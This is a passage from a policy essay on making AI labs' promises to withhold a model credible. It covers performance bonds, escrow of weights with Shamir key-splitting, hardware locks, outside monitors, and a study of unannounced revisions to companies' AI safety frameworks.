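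Other evidence suggests that borrowers follow a convention when they set the penalty. According to Global Trading's *ESG benefits fall short of investors' expectations*, the rating agency Fitch found that most penalties raise the interest rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, with no sign that the increase reflects the difficulty of the target or the cost of reaching it. Some borrowers may profit even if they miss their targets. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) cites a comparison of 102 of these bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. On average, the borrower saved 0.292 percentage points of interest from the start and risked a penalty of only 0.266 points.

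Berrada and colleagues think this comparison exaggerates the saving, because investors may accept a lower rate partly in the hope of collecting the penalty later. But by their measure, 36% of the bonds sold for more than they would have been worth if the penalty had been certain. A lab could likewise gain more from the publicity around a small bond than it would lose by forfeiting the bond.

Ul Haq and Doumbia examined the terms of 208 bonds and found two ways in which borrowers shrink the penalty for missing a target without changing its headline rate. The first is to test the target late, when few interest payments remain. In bonds that raise the rate after a failure, the test comes 57% of the way through the bond's life on average, compared with 36% in bonds that lower the rate after a success. For every extra quarter-point of penalty, the test comes later by 11% of the bond's life. Companies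 with high emissions were also more likely to have late test dates. The second way is to keep the right to repay the bond before the penalty has cost much. A lab could similarly reduce its own penalty by posting a bond that it may withdraw on short notice, or one that expires just before the model is ready to sell.

Investors don't reliably notice when a penalty is weak. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq) studied 561 bonds at the time of issue. Borrowers paid less interest if the contract included a penalty, but the size of the penalty made no systematic difference. Investors do pay some attention to the target. *Sustainability-linked bonds, corporate commitment and the cost of debt* (D'Ercole, Frascati and Fraccalvieri, 2025) finds that companies with easy targets or outdated benchmarks pay higher rates. If a lab's customers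 and rivals behave like the investors in the first study, a token bond would impress them almost as much as a serious one. Outsiders should therefore ask for the lab's estimate of G and do the calculation themselves.

The Climate Bonds Initiative (2024) accepts much of the criticism of these bonds, but blames poor terms and weak plans, not the basic idea. In Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*, the fund manager Michaël Soued says that current penalties are too small to influence large companies, and that the real deterrent is paying more for later loans. If he is right, these companies are still relying mostly on reputation, and the bond only makes a missed target harder to hide.

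### Mines that outlived their bonds

US coal mining shows why a company's promise to pay can be a weak bond. Coal companies must provide a financial guarantee that the land they mine will be restored even if they don't do it themselves. For years regulators let companies that looked financially strong back this guarantee with only their own promise, an arrangement called self-bonding. Then Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, leaving state regulators with guarantees of doubtful value. A lab that only promises to pay $1.25 billion after a breach would be offering a self-bond, so outsiders should want the money to leave the lab's accounts when its promise to withhold the model takes effect.

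Even a bond backed by real money can be far too small to cover the damage. When the operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado abandoned it in 1992, the state held less than $10 million in bonds, and the clean-up cost the public more than $150 million. The amount of such a bond depends on an estimate made before anyone has seen the damage, and the company that supplies much of the information wants the estimate to be low.

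A bond big enough to deter a release may still be too small to repair the harm. In the earlier example, a release could leave the public up to $3 billion worse off, well above the $1.25 billion bond. If the lab wants the bond to compensate people too, it has to post a larger one.

### When people treat a penalty as a price

In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, where teachers had to wait with children whose parents came late. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for coming more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents gradually rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine about three months later. Parents had probably felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, but once there was a fine, they thought of the extra time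 as a service they could buy.

Managers who would have been ashamed to break their word may feel that losing a $0.5 billion bond settles the matter, and customers may agree. Suppose the bond therefore reduces the reputation at stake from $1 billion to $0.4 billion. Enforcement is then 0.8 × ($0.5 billion + $0.4 billion), or $0.72 billion, less than the $0.8 billion without a bond.

The Haifa fine was tiny, and the study doesn't show that a large one would have failed, but it is another reason to avoid very small bonds. The lab can also state in the promise that forfeiting the bond doesn't buy the right to release the model, and that the lab must still close access after a breach.

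### Designing the lab's bond

Dickens and colleagues point out that employers could in theory spend almost nothing on supervision if they required a large deposit from each worker as a bond against cheating. But in the 1980s such deposits were rare, and US companies were spending about $12 billion a year on security. Lack of cash only partly explains why deposits were rare, since most workers could pay something. Dickens and colleagues put more weight on courts that refuse to enforce harsh penalties and on workers who resent being distrusted. A rich lab that volunteers a bond avoids the resentment, but courts may still refuse to enforce a harsh penalty.

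American and English courts generally won't enforce a contract term that sets damages far above the other side's actual loss. The lab's bond is based on what the lab would gain, and the recipient may have lost nothing, so a court might strike the bond out as a penalty. The lab might get round this by copying sustainability-linked bonds, which treat the extra payment for missing a target as part of the price of a loan. The lab could also pay money into a trust in advance and get it back only by meeting the conditions. Nobody would then have to sue the lab for payment, though its lawyers should still expect a challenge.

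Cash is the easiest asset to value and to hold, but shares rise in value if the release succeeds. If the lab is worth $100 billion, a promise to give away new shares equal to 1.25% of the company costs its owners about as much as the cash bond. Using shares doesn't solve the problem of a decisive lead, however. If a release made the company ten times as valuable, the owners would lose $12.5 billion in shares and gain $900 billion.

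A lab can also put its executives' pay at stake. This penalizes the people who make the decision, and the sums can be much smaller than in a company bond. An executive who owns 1% of the lab would gain about $18 million from the release, so $22.5 million in forfeitable pay would offset that gain if the probability of detection were 0.8. However, the other owners would still want the release and could hire a chief executive who had posted nothing. Forfeitable pay therefore works best as an addition to a company bond.

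The lab could instead promise its customers refunds if it releases the model. Thousands of people would then have a reason to notice a breach and claim their money. But some might gladly give up the refund in exchange for early access to the model. The lab could also recover the refunds by raising its prices.

An outsider should be able to establish the trigger from facts, as with Enel's emissions. The rewritten promise for M1 specifies most of these facts, such as use by someone who isn't on the partner list. Clauses about internal use are harder to verify, so attaching the whole bond to them would make long disputes likely. A smaller forfeit for a missing audit report would be easier to apply.

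Whoever judges whether the lab broke its promise must not receive the forfeited bond. Dickens and colleagues observe that an employer who keeps forfeited bonds is tempted to accuse honest workers. Even if the money goes to the Red Cross, the employer can still threaten a worker with forfeiture to get longer hours or lower pay. A judge who has other business with the lab could use the bond as leverage in the same way. With $1.25 billion at stake, the lab might also offer the judge a great deal for a favourable ruling. The arbitrator already named in the annex has little other business with the lab and must publish reasons, which makes both kinds of abuse harder.

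Who receives the money affects how much the loss hurts the lab. If it goes to a cause that the lab's managers support, and they value each dollar given to it at 50 cents, the bond has to be twice as large, at $2.5 billion, to have the same effect. Paying a rival would hurt more and would give that rival a strong reason to watch for breaches, but also a reason to invent them. A fund that repairs widely used software would at least help the people put at risk by a release. The lab should have no say in how the fund spends the money.

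None of this works if somebody else bears the loss. Insurers are usually reluctant to cover deliberate acts, but a large customer or investor that wants the model released could secretly agree to reimburse the lab. A surety company, which posts the bond for a fee, is acceptable if it can reclaim the whole sum from the lab after a breach. It would then have its own reasons to watch the lab closely. The annex could cover these points as follows:

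11. *Bond.* When the promise begins, the company pays $1.25 billion into an independent trust. The trustee returns $375 million after each of the first three months and the rest after the fourth. Repayments stop while the certifier finds that rivals are not catching up as expected.
12. *Forfeiture.* The arbitrator decides within 14 days of a complaint whether a breach has occurred. If so, the trustee pays half of the remaining bond to the software repair fund at once, and the other half a week later unless the company has closed all unauthorised access. If the company has published M1's weights, the trustee pays everything at once.
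13. *No reimbursement.* Nobody may insure the company against forfeiture or repay it afterwards. The chief executive and the head of finance confirm each month that no such arrangement exists. A hidden one counts as a breach.

Splitting the payment gives the lab a reason to reverse a breach quickly. A lab that closes access after a week loses half the bond and has earned only a week's extra sales.

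### Penalties that the law already provides

A lab that posts no bond still faces some legal penalties for misleading people. The table compares these penalties with the hypothetical lab's gain of $1.8 billion.

| Source of liability | Most the lab would pay | What it would take to reach $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1,800 violations |
| Federal Trade Commission, first case of deception | Usually no fine | Out of reach |
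| Federal Trade Commission, breach of an earlier order | $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate | About 34,000 violations |
| Lawsuits by investors | The losses that investors can prove | Very large losses among investors who relied on the promise |

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that sincerely promised to withhold a model and changed its mind a year later could rely on the good-faith exception. The fines also cover breaches of a developer's own framework, so a promise carries more legal weight if it is written into the framework, at least until the lab revises it. But even if a court counted each day of a six-month release as a separate violation, the fines would total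 about $180 million, a tenth of what the lab would gain.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 exposed it to lawsuits from public shareholders. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them and that they lost money as a result. The rule is poorly suited to a broken promise to withhold a model, because a profitable release would probably raise the share price. The investors with a claim would be those who sold too cheaply because they believed the promise. If the release added $1.8 billion to the invented lab's value and these investors had sold a tenth of its shares, they would have lost about $180 million. Shareholders could lose far more if the release led to a disaster or a ban, but a lab that expected either would be less tempted to release the model.

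Federal law also protects a company's statements about its plans if the statements come with meaningful warnings about what might change. That protection doesn't extend to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a promise in the prospectus is riskier to break than one in a blog post. Even in a prospectus, an accurate description of a genuine plan doesn't become a false statement because the company later drops the plan.

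The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it might treat a lab's broken promise the same way if customers had signed long contracts because they expected no better model. For a first offence, it normally obtains an order against repeating the conduct, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for it to recover money for consumers. A company that breaks such an order can pay far more. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, well above the invented lab's G, to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. But the commission issues these orders after accusing a company of breaking the law, so a lab can't ask for one in advance to make its promise more believable.

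## Putting the model weights or keys in escrow

A lab that has posted a bond can still release the model if it is willing to lose the money. With escrow, a third party holds something the lab needs to release the model, so the lab can't release it alone.

Companies already use escrow for a different purpose, to protect customers who depend on custom-built software in case the developer goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. To maintain the program themselves, customers would need its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, which developers usually guard as a trade secret. The developer therefore deposits the code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer only after an event named in the contract, such as bankruptcy. The contract also requires the developer to deposit new versions and limits what the customer may do with the code. Some agents build the program from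 the deposited code to check that it matches the version the customer uses.

In ordinary software escrow, the developer keeps its own copy of the code, because customers fear that the developer will disappear. People who rely on a promise to withhold a model fear that the lab will release it, and depositing a copy with a third party would not prevent that. The lab has to give up something it needs in order to release the model.

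Bankruptcy can undermine either arrangement. Creditors may have a legal claim to everything a failed developer owned, including code in escrow. A failed lab's best model could be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell it, so the escrow contract should try to bind anyone who later acquires the weights.

### What an outsider could hold

The lab could give a custodian its only copy of the weights. This might suit a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. It doesn't suit the invented lab's M1, because the promise lets staff and up to 60 partners keep using it. Anyone who stole the weights from the custodian could also run the model.

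A decryption key is safer to hand over than the weights themselves. The lab encrypts the weights so that they can't be read without the key, and an outsider keeps the key. A typical key is a number of up to 78 digits, short enough to write on a card. But the lab needs the key whenever it starts the model, and it can then save an unencrypted copy of the weights.

An outsider could instead hold a signing key, which is needed to produce digital signatures that anyone can check. The lab could set up its servers to run M1 only for users on a list the outsider has signed. Staff could then use M1 every day, but adding customers would require a new signature. However, the lab owns the servers and could rebuild them without the check.

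The outsider could also control the chips. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. An independent company could host M1 for a lab in much the same way, and limiting the number of chips would also limit how many customers the lab could serve.

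*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a party might wait until it gets its deposit back and then break its promise. This is a much bigger problem for a bond than for a key, because the lab gets the key back only when the promise ends.

### Splitting a key among five holders

One person with the whole key could lose it or sell it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a key so that any group of at least a chosen size can rebuild it and smaller groups learn nothing about it. His opening example is eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while with Shamir's method each scientist keeps only one number.

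The method uses the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve, while two points leave it open. Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Someone picks two more numbers at random, say 7 and 3, and writes

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means dividing each result by 97 and keeping the remainder. The five holders receive the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 21 and 55. For example, f(4) is 42 + 28 + 48 = 118 before the division, and the remainder is 21.

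The secret is the value of f at zero. For any quadratic, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the first three holders calculate

3·52 − 3·68 + 90 = 42

Other groups of three use different multipliers. The last three holders calculate 10·90 − 15·21 + 6·55 = 915, which also leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

If only the first two holders pool their numbers, they learn nothing about the secret. A third share of 48 would make the secret 0, a share of 49 would make it 1, and so on through all 97 possibilities, which are equally likely. Cutting a key into three strings of digits would be less secure, because anyone with two strings would only have to guess the third. Real systems use the same method with a prime number far larger than 97.

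Whoever picks the curve knows the key. If the lab picks it, the lab can keep the key or hand out shares that can't be combined to recover it. Since 1985 cryptographers have developed methods that let holders check that their shares belong to the same key. Holders can also generate a key jointly, so that nobody ever sees the whole key, and the lab should ask them to do so.

### Loss, bribery and court orders

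The invented lab could give the five shares to the certifier, the trustee who holds its bond, a commercial escrow firm, a university and a government AI institute, provided they are as independent of the lab as the panel that approves a release. The lab should also keep a separate key and encrypt M1 under both keys, so that the holders can't release M1 without it.

If one or two of the five shares are lost, any three remaining holders can rebuild the key and issue new shares. If three are lost, nobody can rebuild the key, and the lab loses M1 unless a readable copy survives. Three holders who refuse to cooperate can also block a release that meets every condition, though one or two can't. Shamir notes that a group can become paralysed if every member has a veto.

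A single share is useless on its own, so a buyer would have to bribe three holders. If a release were worth $1.8 billion to the hypothetical lab, it could offer each of them almost $600 million. Holders should therefore face heavy penalties for selling their shares, and should hand them over only for a release that the panel has publicly approved.

A court or a parliamentary committee could order a holder to produce a share. One share reveals nothing, but a court with power over three holders could obtain the key. Spreading the holders over at least three countries, with no more than two in any one, makes this much harder. A government could still order the lab to supply its own key, and it might persuade other governments to help.

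During a long promise, shares may leak one at a time. Shamir suggests replacing the curve while keeping the same secret. For instance, the holders could switch to 42 + 12x + 4x², which gives the new shares 58, 82, 17, 57 and 8. A thief who combined the first two old shares with the third new one would get 66 instead of 42. Everyone has to destroy their old shares, or a thief could still collect three of them and recover the secret.

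*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers whether a state with powerful AI could take its deposit back by force. A lab would be more likely to use M1 to break into the holders' computers, so the holders should keep their shares on paper or on devices that never connect to a network.

### Building the lock into the chips

On ordinary computers, a lab that runs M1 can copy the readable weights from the machine's memory. Several groups have proposed hardware that would let a lab use a model without being able to take it elsewhere.

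*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends model locking for high-risk training. A secure processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and encrypts any piece of the weights that leaves the chip during training. The lab can train and test the model, but the weights won't run on other chips unless a third party, such as a regulator or a group of organisations that have to agree, issues a key. The chips would need changes, and the paper cites an estimate of one to five years for the remaining research.

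Locking does not prevent misuse inside the lab. The promise about M1 allows internal use, which creates a loophole. If the chips that serve the lab's staff can also answer customers' requests, the lab can sell access to M1 without moving the weights.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce a wider range of rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that can inspect all the data and instructions passing in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. An owner could bind its chips to a rule for a fixed period, during which it could not cancel the rule and could prove to others that the rule was in force.

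The invented lab could bind its chips in this way until 1 September 2027, with a rule that they send M1's weights only to other chips on a list. For longer promises, Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing the commitment some time before it expires, so that a failure to renew warns everyone else. The rule could also require a licence that outsiders renew every few weeks. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch chips off from a distance, because an owner could block a shutdown signal.

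Nobody has yet built a complete flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical protection and the software for checking claims could take several years to develop, and that early versions may be less secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure.

Even a perfect flexHEG could not detect who ultimately benefits from a computation, so it could not distinguish an approved partner from a customer using that partner's account. It could more easily enforce a cap on the number of chips that run M1. A general release needs far more computing power than serving a few dozen partners, so a tight cap would keep any secret sales small.

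The closest working product comes from OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing. Its Weight Custody Manifest, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, keeps a model encrypted until a server proves it meets certain conditions. The server requests a single-use challenge from a "key broker", and the server's chips return a signed report that ties the challenge to the software they are running. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and have not been revoked, then sends a decryption key that only that server can use.

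OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and on protected AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, since it uses made-up reports and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The system also serves a different purpose, which is to protect the company that built the model from customers who run it on their own machines, and that company sets the conditions. For the system to support a promise, the five holders and the lab would have to run the broker and set the conditions together.

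Physical attacks are harder to deal with. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting models from the strongest attackers, notes that AI chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A chip buyer worried about remote hackers may accept that, but when a lab promises to withhold a model, the possible attacker is the lab itself, which owns the building and can open the machines whenever it likes.

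Moving the machines to an independent host would remove that opportunity. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes a company loading its model into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, while a second organisation shares control over how the model is used. If the invented lab did this at the host's site, the enclave would protect the weights from the host's staff, while guards employed by the host would protect the enclave from the lab. Existing chips could support a basic version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that current hardware can protect weights, although most of it doesn't yet allow full control through the chip itself.

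### Copies, retraining and theft

A lab can put every key in escrow and still keep a second copy of the model, since storing several terabytes costs only a few hundred dollars a year. A lab can prove that it still has a file by answering random mathematical challenges about the contents, but no similar test can prove that nobody has another copy. Copies may also survive by accident in backups or on a cloud company's machines. Snapshots from late in training are nearly as useful as the final model, because the lab would only have to repeat the last part of training.

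A lab could keep the weights in a few data centres from the start of training, with security that another party can verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this but warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years. Outsiders know little about how labs store their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed, and the security of model weights had the lowest average score, at 22.9%, with eleven companies scoring zero. Withholding some details may be prudent, because a full description of the defences would help thieves.

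If escrow starts only after a model has been in ordinary use for months, as it would have with Mythos Preview, it can't rule out copies made before then. But a secret copy is of little use to the lab unless some of its engineers know about it, and any of them might tell the certifier. The bond can cover this risk if the lab forfeits it whenever an undeclared copy is discovered.

The lab can also train the model again, and this gets cheaper as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 sets of test questions on a common scale and used it to estimate how quickly the computing power needed for a given ability falls. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives that estimate as about sixfold a year. At that rate, a $200 million training run would cost about $82 million after six months ($200 million/√6) and $33 million after a year.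 The rate is uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. At the low end, the run would still cost about $141 million after six months.

For the invented lab, the delay from retraining matters more than the cost. Suppose M1 cost $200 million to train, and the lab would need two months to repeat the work. If it started on the first day of the promise, it would have four months left to sell the new model before rivals caught up. It would earn $1.2 billion and spend $200 million on training, so G falls from $1.8 billion to $1 billion. That is still more than the lab's enforcement of $0.8 billion, but G drops below it after about three weeks, compared with more than three months without escrow. The bond could shrink from $1.25 billion to $0.25 billion.

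These figures assume that the lab has no other reason to train a similar model. But labs train successors all the time, and one as capable as M1 might be ready for sale a month into the promise at no extra cost. The temptation to break the promise would then be almost as large as before. Escrow locks up only one model's weights, so if the lab promises to withhold a level of ability, someone also has to test its new models.

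Adding holders to an escrow also gives thieves more targets. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of being robbed while the promise is in force. If five holders each had a complete readable copy of M1, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%. If they instead held Shamir's shares of the key, a thief would need three of the five, and the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Adding five more holders while still requiring only three shares would raise it to about 1.2%, so a lab that wants more holders should also raise the number of shares needed to rebuild the key. Real thefts may not be independent, since one flaw in the holders' shared software could expose all of them.

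The invented lab could add three paragraphs to its annex:

14. *Host.* An independent company runs M1 on a fixed number of servers, enough for the staff and partners that this text allows. The lab uses them remotely and has no physical access.
15. *Keys.* Outside those servers, M1's weights and all its training snapshots stay encrypted. Decrypting them elsewhere takes the lab's key and three of the five outside shares. Until 1 September 2027, the holders supply shares for a general release only if the panel has approved it.
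16. *Copies and retraining.* When the promise begins, the lab lists every copy of M1 and destroys those that it doesn't place under paragraphs 14 and 15. An undeclared copy is a breach. The lab reports every training run that costs more than $20 million, and the certifier tests the resulting model before outsiders may use it.

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, the cost of retraining M1 from scratch would stay above $20 million for about 15 months. A lab could stay under the limit by starting from a hidden snapshot, so the certifier should also test any new model the lab sells.

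### Deleting the weights or hiring a monitor

A lab could destroy the model instead of locking it up. Nobody could then bribe the holders or steal the file, but outsiders would again have no proof that the lab had deleted every copy. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Such a statement is more believable than a blog post because prosecutors can punish a false oath, but outsiders still have to take the company's word for it.

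A lab that deletes the weights can still retrain the model, so deletion prevents retraining no better than escrow does, and the lab loses more. It can no longer use the model in research or let defenders use it to repair software, and outside scientists can't study why the model misbehaved. If the reason for withholding the model disappears, the lab has to pay to train it again. Labs have shown little interest in deleting weights. One lab's safety framework included a commitment to delete them in some circumstances, but the lab later removed it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists.

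An outside monitor can examine the lab's records and computers, without locking up the weights or keys, and certify that the lab has not released the model or widened access beyond the agreed limits. The monitor could also notice things that a key holder would miss, such as a retrained copy or growing internal use. But it can only report a breach, perhaps after it has happened.

| Arrangement | What it can prove | Who has direct proof | Use by labs so far |
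|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The lab can't use the locked copy outside the agreed limits without the holders | The holders, the host and whoever inspects the hardware | No publicly known case for a withheld model |
| Deletion | The lab destroyed the copies it declared | Witnesses to the deletion | A commitment in one safety framework, since removed |
| Monitor | Inspectors found no breach in the period they examined | The inspectors | Outside assessments of other matters, but no known certificate of non-release |

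Anthropic has taken steps towards the third arrangement. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the report's conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

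Such evaluators could also check new models against M1. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs limit their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. An evaluator could compare a new model's loss with M1's to catch a repeat of M1's training early. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, so the evaluator would also have to test for hacking ability.

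Anthropic said it deleted parts of METR's report to keep confidential information from other AI developers. A certificate of non-release would raise this problem less often, because it only needs to state whether the lab kept within its published limits, and that answer would give rivals little help in building their own models.

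## Checking how published commitments are rewritten and kept

A lab that wants to sell a withheld model can rewrite its promise instead of breaking it, and a certificate that the lab stayed within its published limits would then mean little. Outsiders without time to compare the two versions line by line will rely on the lab's own announcement or changelog. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much those readers miss when AI companies revise their safety frameworks.

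### How to audit a revision

An auditor first needs a dated copy of every version, because companies sometimes replace a file on their website without changing its version label. Zhu found nine such files. In one of them, Meta had narrowed its framework to exclude models that only matched the most capable ones. Anthropic publishes a changelog for a separate compliance document but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the changelog against them. The auditor should also record each file's hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change.

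The auditor then splits the old version into separate commitments and looks for the counterpart of each in the new one. Zhu counts any sentence that commits the company to a practice as a commitment, whether it uses "must" or only "may". The new version may retain, strengthen, weaken or remove each commitment, or the company may have moved it to another document. A commitment that appears only in the new version is an addition. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

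Finally, the auditor asks whether someone who had read only the company's account would know about each change. A change is announced if that reader would learn what kind of commitment changed and in which direction, partly announced if the account only points to the commitment or its general area, and silent otherwise.

Suppose the invented lab issues a new version of its promise about M1 and explains, "We now name new partners within three days. We have also updated our partner limits."

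| Old version | New version | Type of change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company names each partner within seven days | Within three days | Strengthened | Announced |
| Up to 60 partners | Up to 600 partners | Weakened | Partly announced |
| An auditor reports on internal use every month | Every year | Weakened | Silent |
| Staff may use 10% of the company's computing power for M1 | The same | Retained | Not counted |

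Zhu's silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company doesn't identify in its account. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. In this example the strict rate is two out of three, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 33%. Companies can usually revise ordinary safety frameworks whenever they like, but under the promise about M1 the lab may not loosen the promise before the end date. Each weakened clause would therefore be a breach, and anyone who had made the comparison could complain to the arbitrator.

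### What companies left out of their accounts

Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve companies that published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The collection has 43 versions, including the replaced files. Seven of the companies had issued at least one new version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Four of the pairs are revisions by xAI, which published no account of them. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes.

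On the strict reading, 252 of these changes (64%) were silent, compared with 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. The difference comes from the third of all changes that companies only partly announced, by naming a general area without saying what had changed. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 75% of these. Zhu counted 173 new commitments separately, and including them lowers the share to just under half of all changes. Whether a framework became weaker overall depends on how much the new commitments are worth, which these counts don't measure.

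Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies mentioned the area about as often in both cases, but were less likely to say which way the commitment had changed when they had weakened it. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who write announcements may be keener on the new measures.

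Language models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. When two further models coded a sample of fifty commitments, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced them, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to use. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's own policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the data, so others could repeat the coding.

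### The rewriting of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic made the largest revision in the study in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Zhu found 86 material changes, in which Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Of these changes, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. The table shows five of the changes.

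| Commitment in version 2.2 | What replaced it | Zhu's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of a model that needs stronger security until the security is in place | Delay development in certain situations that depend on competitors | Weakened, announced |
| Delete a model's weights if nothing else can protect them adequately | Nothing | Removed, announced |
| Reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements | A report on risks every three to six months | Weakened, partly announced |
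| Keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Nothing | Removed, silent |
| Plan security audits, including independent tests by renowned experts | A more general statement in a separate compliance document | Moved, silent |

The pause and the deletion of weights matter most for a promise to withhold a model. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to monitor each new model during pretraining and to pause training if the model became as capable as one that required the stronger security standard. Deletion was a last resort if interim protections failed, and the company expected to need such measures rarely. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay if it has a clear lead. It also promises a delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has good protections, and it will then wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise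 covers a close race with a careless rival.

Zhu is generous in classifying these two changes as announced. Anthropic's announcement explained at length that the company wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", but mentioned neither pausing training nor deleting weights. Zhu first classified the change on deleting weights as partly announced, then decided that a general statement about looser commitments was enough to count it as announced. To learn whether Anthropic would still delete weights it couldn't protect, a reader would have had to compare the two policies.

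Anthropic had also promised in version 2.2 to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. This does not seem to have kept the promise, which Anthropic repeated in the new version.

Anthropic had begun to weaken the pledge to pause in October 2024, sixteen months before version 3.0. The first version, from 2023, contained the pledge in its broadest form. The October 2024 revision replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", although it kept a narrower pledge to pause training. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, but a reader who compared the two texts would have noticed it.

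### Revisions at other companies

The strict rate was above 55% in seven of the eight pairs with an account, so Anthropic's results are not unusual.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
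| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account |

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI said it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. In version 2, it kept only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its own discretion, and it didn't list the change among the twelve items in its changelog. OpenAI also added an unlisted footnote saying that models distilled or fine-tuned from one below its "High" danger threshold would ordinarily need no further safety measures.

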